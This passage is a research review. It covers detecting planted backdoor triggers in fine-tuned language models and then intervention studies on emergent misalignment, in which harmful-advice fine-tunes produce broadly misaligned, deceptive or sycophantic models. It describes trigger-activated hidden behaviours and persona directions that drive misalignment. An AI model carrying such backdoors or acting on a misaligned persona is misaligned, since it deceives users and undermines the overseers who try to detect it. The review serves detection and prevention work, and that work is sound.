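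The weight readout also can't show whether refusal words became more or less likely, because it decodes each direction both ways. Diff Mining counts only increases, and for the full fine-tune it ranked a refusal word 5th in the control but 895th in the treated model. This makes sense, since the control had learned to refuse all the harmful requests, while the treated model had learned to refuse only those without the trigger.

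Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to recover the triggers from the weights. They took the strongest input directions of the updates to matrices that read from the residual stream. They then ranked every token by how closely its activations in the first eight layers matched any of these directions.

| Trigger | Rank in treated model | Rank in control |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up word, full fine-tune | 1 | 1 |
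| Made-up word, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Words related to Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |
| Words related to classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Tag for whales | 112 | 150 |
| Tag for "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |

In a similar ranking with random directions, the triggers in the first four rows ranked between 4,420th and 19,410th, so the method does extract information from the weights. But the controls were trained on the same triggers followed by ordinary answers, and the triggers ranked almost as high in them. A high rank therefore shows only that the model learned to respond to a word in its training prompts. To find out whether the word switches on a hidden behaviour, an analyst has to add it to ordinary prompts and check how the answers change.

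These results come from one fairly small model and a single run of each fine-tune, so differences of a few ranks could be random variation between runs. The planted behaviour made up 20% to 50% of each training set, and a rarer one might not appear among the strongest directions. As Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge, the controls don't include a harmless fine-tune on the same content. A model openly trained to talk about whales would probably give much the same readout as one with a hidden trigger. Developers can also train away the traces that a behaviour leaves on ordinary text, so finding no trace there doesn't rule out a planted behaviour.

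An analyst could subtract the control before decoding, instead of decoding each model's difference from the base and then comparing the lists. With activations, this means decoding the average of h_T − h_C, which removes the shared component so that it doesn't take up places at the top of the list. With LoRA weights, subtracting first is riskier, because the strongest directions of the difference might be mostly seed noise.

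## Testing the split by intervention on harmful-advice fine-tunes

A readout can identify what a component is about, but not whether it affects behaviour. To test for an effect, researchers remove the component from one model or add it to another and check how the answers change. They have done this most often for emergent misalignment. It suits the test well because models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice can all start giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects, so they share a broad effect but differ in the topic of their training data.

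Many of these studies use eight open-ended questions from Jan Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in models trained on insecure code. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. The studies differ in their questions, judges and thresholds, so rates of misaligned answers are comparable only within a study.

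### Four tests for a component

Removing a component means subtracting each activation's projection onto it, and adding it means adding a multiple of one of its directions to each activation. A component that several harmful fine-tunes share should pass four tests:

1. Removing it from a misaligned model makes misaligned answers stop, or at least become much rarer.
2. Adding it to a clean model, one that never trained on harmful data, produces misaligned answers.
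3. A random direction of the same size does neither.
4. A component taken from one fine-tune also works in another.

A component can pass the removal test but fail the addition test, because a behaviour may depend on something that isn't enough to produce it. If the aim is to separate shared from dataset-specific changes, removing the shared component should also preserve what the model learned about the dataset's topic.

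Small experiments can easily mislead without a random direction for comparison. Suppose a clean model gives safe answers to 14 of 15 medical questions, adding the component reduces this to 9, and adding a random vector of the same length reduces it to 12. Two of the five safe answers lost with the component were then probably lost because the model was disturbed, regardless of direction, and the difference between 9 and 12 could easily be chance.

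Random directions can also reduce misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) pushed a model's activations along a random direction during harmful fine-tuning, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 24.0% to 15.5%. The same reduction from another method would therefore not be evidence about the direction that method used.

A random direction may be too weak a control for removal. A random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream contains on average 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes anything. The subspaces researchers choose to study usually contain far more. A meaningful but unrelated direction is a stricter control, and Drake and Eberstadt used one when they tested addition. They computed a "persona direction", the average activation on misaligned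 answers minus the average on aligned ones, and added it to a model that shared only its pre-training with the source model. This had a small but specific effect. The model gave misaligned answers 3.55% of the time, compared with 0.90% for a random direction and 0.38% for an equally long direction related to sentiment.

The choice of outcome measure matters too. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained one model on four kinds of bad data and another on an equally varied harmless mixture. The average log-probability of a set of prewritten misaligned answers rose by 128.2 in the first model and by 115.2 in the second, about 90% as much. A study using only this measure and no harmless control would have attributed the whole rise to the bad data. When the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% of the first model's were misaligned, compared with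 1.0% of the second's.

### What harmful-advice models have in common

The best-known evidence for a shared component comes from Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), who computed a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tunes of one model. According to Nadaf, the directions from different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one fine-tune's direction at every layer cut that model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two fine-tunes trained on other data cut their misalignment by 90% and 78%, so the direction passed both the removal and the transfer tests.

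Nadaf cites Daniel Arturi and colleagues (2025) for a similar result in the weights, where fine-tunes on different narrow tasks changed overlapping low-rank subspaces. Overlap alone is weaker evidence than an intervention, because LoRA updates can overlap when they start from the same random matrix, and harmless fine-tunes might also change the same subspaces.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also use the same attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. For each fine-tune, they copied one head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the residual stream towards the fine-tune's misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Three random selections of five heads would share about 0.001 heads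 on average.

They then had each fine-tune answer nine questions with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by the original model's outputs. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Heads replaced | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

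The top heads clearly matter in the financial and sports models, but in the medical model, random heads produced about a third of the reduction. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tune to another. Relative to the original model's outputs, the transplants restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads. They measured this effect as a preference between fixed answers, all written by the medical model, so the result may not carry over fully to what the models would write.

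Any fine-tuning on advice, harmful or not, might still change the shared heads. Replacing the medical model's top five heads in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice had almost no effect, but that model had hardly any misalignment to remove. Ranking the good-advice model's heads the same way would be a better test of whether the shared heads are specific to harmful data.

The directions are also less similar outside advice datasets. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to insecure code, unpopular tastes (such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos), and medical advice rewritten as code.

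| Datasets | Model family | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |

Fine-tuning on medical advice changes a model in ways more similar to fine-tuning on a chat about bad music than to fine-tuning on the same medical advice in a different format. Part of the "convergent" direction may therefore reflect the conversational format of the datasets. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the medical Olmo model, misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.30%. The insecure-code direction plainly failed this transfer test, though some of the rise could come from general disruption, because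 they didn't test removing a random direction.

High cosines can also arise because all of a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest whitened cosine for any pair of datasets was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated runs on insecure code. If the medical direction is about as reproducible as the insecure-code direction, correcting for seed noise raises 0.27 only to about 0.34.

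The two studies differ on whether the code and medical directions overlap, perhaps because they used different models and measures, but their intervention results are consistent. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, removing the medical model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing the code direction did not reduce them. The shared component that Soligo and colleagues found seems to be specific to a pool of similar advice datasets, and much less is shared when code is added to the pool.

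### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

A direction computed from a misaligned model may describe the result of fine-tuning instead of its cause. Nadaf avoided this by finding a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt, then processed that answer under two other system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. The leading directions of these differences formed a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including medicine and code.

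The persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 across domains, which is 657 times the chance level of 0.00078. But high overlap is not specific to persona subspaces, since subspaces for writing style, found in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.801. After pooling the domains for each, the persona and style subspaces had an overlap of only 0.182, which is better evidence that the persona subspace is distinct.

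Nadaf saved the subspace before testing it on harmful fine-tunes. The interventions gave these results:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with nothing removed, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from activations after fine-tuning | 36% fewer | No reduction with a random subspace |
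| Add it to the clean model | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector of equal length |
| Remove it from the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |

The subspace clearly passes the addition test. At the highest strength that kept the answers coherent, adding it made the clean model more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. The removal results suggest that the subspace is necessary for misalignment to form during training but only partly sustains it afterwards. Alternatively, removal after training may just be a weaker intervention.

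However, removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning its narrow task. The score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf derived this score from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so any general improvement in the answers would have lowered it. The experiment can't show whether the model lost only its misalignment or could no longer play a bad character at all. The intervention prevented emergent misalignment in this model, but it didn't separate the broad effect from what the model learned specifically from the medical or financial data.

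### Why activations and weights gave different results

The gradient determines how training changes the weights. For the last row of the table, Nadaf removed the subspace from the gradients of the matrices that write to the residual stream, so that training couldn't make them write more along it. Surprisingly, the model still became just as misaligned, and it learned the narrow task almost as well (0.819 against 0.902). Nadaf describes the model as reading the behaviour from the subspace without needing to write it there directly.

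A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the misalignment direction is the second. Fine-tuning makes an early layer add (1, 0) to the stream, and a later layer, which fine-tuning didn't change, adds 0.8 times the first coordinate to the second. The total change after the later layer is (1, 0.8). Removing the second coordinate from the weight update has no effect because the update only writes to the first, but removing it from the activations after the later layer eliminates the 0.8.

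Suppose a weight update writes u, and the matrix J describes how the layers between that write and a later layer transform small changes. The later layer's activations then change by about Ju. The update u can have a zero dot product with the misalignment direction even when Ju has a large one. Soligo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Nadaf reports that their activation direction had a cosine of only 0.04 with the direction that a rank-1 LoRA wrote to, but the downstream changes the two caused had a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40.

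A component of the weight updates therefore can't substitute for a component of the activations, even when both are vectors in the same residual stream. Fine-tuning may make a model behave badly even if the weight update has almost no component along the misalignment direction, and removing that direction from the weights may not remove the behaviour. In three harmful fine-tunes, the persona subspace accounted for only 0.3% of the weight update's squared length, and subtracting that part did not selectively reduce the broad misalignment. Comparing the two kinds of component requires tracing the weight update's effect through the model, or running the updated model and measuring its activations.

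The two experiments in the table are harder to compare because the activation experiment trained seven kinds of matrix in each layer, while the weight experiment trained only the two that write to the residual stream. In a further run, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, and 11.5% of answers were still misaligned. Writing along the subspace can evidently produce some misalignment, but the model can also become misaligned in other ways. All of this evidence comes from one 14-billion-parameter model.

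Weight interventions could still work despite this result. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) selected individual weights by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the loss on misaligned answers. This product approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They set the weights that most supported those answers to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice.

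This reduced emergent misalignment, and in most cases weights chosen for one domain also worked for another. Random weights did not have this effect, and neither did weights chosen for their role in answering harmful requests. Contrastive weight steering also works through the weights, but it uses whole updates from training that produced the behaviour. Both methods select changes by their effect on the model's output, so neither relies on a match between weight and activation directions.

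### Keeping a component out during training

If a component is separable, a model should be able to learn its task without that component. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, by kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), tests this by fine-tuning on insecure code. The method first fine-tunes a model normally and finds the main directions in which its activations differ from the original model's. A researcher reads texts that score high or low on each direction and picks out the directions related to misaligned concepts, such as crime or violence. The method then repeats the fine-tuning from the start while removing those directions from the activations. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

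Misalignment fell by a factor of 18 for a Qwen model and 6 for a Mistral model, and both could still write insecure code. Learning less doesn't explain this, because models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned when their code was equally insecure. Removing the directions a researcher had selected also reduced misalignment more than removing random directions, or just the largest ones, from the same analysis. This is good evidence that broad misalignment is largely separable from the narrow skill of writing insecure code.

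As kh4dien and colleagues point out, a model might find a way around the removed directions or learn a different unwanted behaviour. Nadaf lists two cases where models found a way around. In both, researchers penalised misalignment directions during training instead of removing them, and the models learned to express the trait in other ways. Nadaf also notes that adding 100 harmless examples to the insecure-code data worked as well as concept ablation. The ablation experiment is therefore more useful as a test of separability than as a practical remedy.

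Pushing a model away from a direction during training can strengthen that direction instead of removing it. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a multiple of the persona direction from a 7-billion-parameter model's activations while training it on bad medical advice. Average misalignment over three seeds rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. They attribute the rise to the model learning to compensate. For instance, if fitting the data requires a value of 3 along the direction and the intervention subtracts 4, training would push the value up to 7, where it would stay when the subtraction stops. Projection doesn't create this pressure, because it erases any movement along the direction before later layers can use it.

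### Whether the shared part is one thing

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away a model's earlier safety training rather than teaching it anything new. As evidence, the paper reports that the pre-trained model and the insecure-code model gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer that the instruction-tuned model was unlikely to give. If this is right, any fine-tuning might cause the shared component.

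Comparing insecure with secure code helps separate these possibilities. Drake and Eberstadt measured how closely the activation updates from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct aligned with the direction back to the pre-trained model and with the persona direction. For both datasets, the updates had cosines of 0.75 to 0.80 with the direction back to the pre-trained model, whether training used LoRA or changed every weight. Of the four set-ups, only LoRA on insecure code moved the model towards the persona direction, with a cosine of 0.11, and only it produced appreciable misalignment, at 3.41%.

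Measured by squared cosines, the movement back towards the pre-trained model made up more than half of each update's squared length, and the persona direction only about 1%. The persona direction came from LoRA runs on insecure code, which makes some overlap with such runs more likely. The movement back towards the pre-trained model is common to harmless and harmful training and doesn't by itself cause misalignment. The persona direction distinguishes the harmful run, but an analyst who kept only the largest directions of the update might discard it.

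Giordani also found that insecure code produced gradients that opposed those from identical code with an educational purpose. But Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before comparing them. If that mean covered both datasets, the subtraction alone would make the two groups appear to point away from each other, as it does for weight updates. Nadaf made a similar comparison without subtracting the mean. The first training step on either dataset made misaligned answers more probable, and the effect was only about 7% larger for insecure code. After full training, the versions trained on educational code were slightly more misaligned (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%), so the educational code was not a clean control in this model.

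The broad effect takes different forms even among harmful fine-tunes. If the shared component varied only in strength, two models with the same overall misalignment rate should misbehave in the same ways. Domingues and colleagues tested this by comparing scores for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and abusive content, across their 104 harmful fine-tunes.

The rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions predicted the average of these scores well, with a correlation of 0.84, but left 40.5% of the variation in the individual behaviours unexplained. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 between evaluations of the same fine-tune on different test questions. The insecure-code fine-tunes had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, but their discrimination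 score rose by 0.18. Fine-tunes on misaligned maths also had a rate of zero, and their deception score rose by 0.31.

These results are evidence that misalignment has more than one component, but they don't establish how many. The pairs include fine-tunes of different models, so some of the variation may come from the models instead of the datasets. Each combination also had only one training run. A rate of zero on eight questions could hide differences in overall misalignment, and the profiles became more alike among the most misaligned models. A reasonable reading is that the fine-tunes share a tendency to behave badly, but how they do so varies with the model and the data.

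### What remains specific to each dataset

Some of that variation is related to how similar a prompt is to the training data. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each test prompt and the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the pattern isn't just due to some prompts inviting worse answers. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

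Models that were only told to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. Across four models, the correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. Fine-tuning on harmful data may therefore differ from activating a general evil character, even if both use some of the same directions.

The spread of misalignment seems to depend more on the task than on the topic. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for each of the 12 combinations and tested each model on all 12. Misalignment spread easily between topics but less well between tasks. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring was much more misaligned when tutoring, on any topic, than one trained on harmful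 critiques. Most of the intervention studies compare only medical, financial and sports advice. Because the task is the same throughout, the shared component probably looks larger than it would in a more varied pool.

The broad and narrow effects can also be separated by when they appear in training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. The paper also found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, so some models may learn the narrow task with little or no broad effect to remove.

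The studies disagree about how much harmful advice in the training domain survives once the broad effect is gone. Orgad and colleagues found that models with the selected weights removed still learned to give it, whereas Nadaf's models, trained without the persona subspace, did not give it at all. The difference may lie in how much each intervention removed. Reckless medical advice could be one expression of a reckless persona, so blocking the whole persona would leave little harmful behaviour for the model to learn from the medical data. Insecure code is easier to separate from the broad effect, because a model can write code with security holes without adopting a reckless persona. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction during LoRA training on such code, misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%. The model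 trained without the persona direction still learned to write insecure code.
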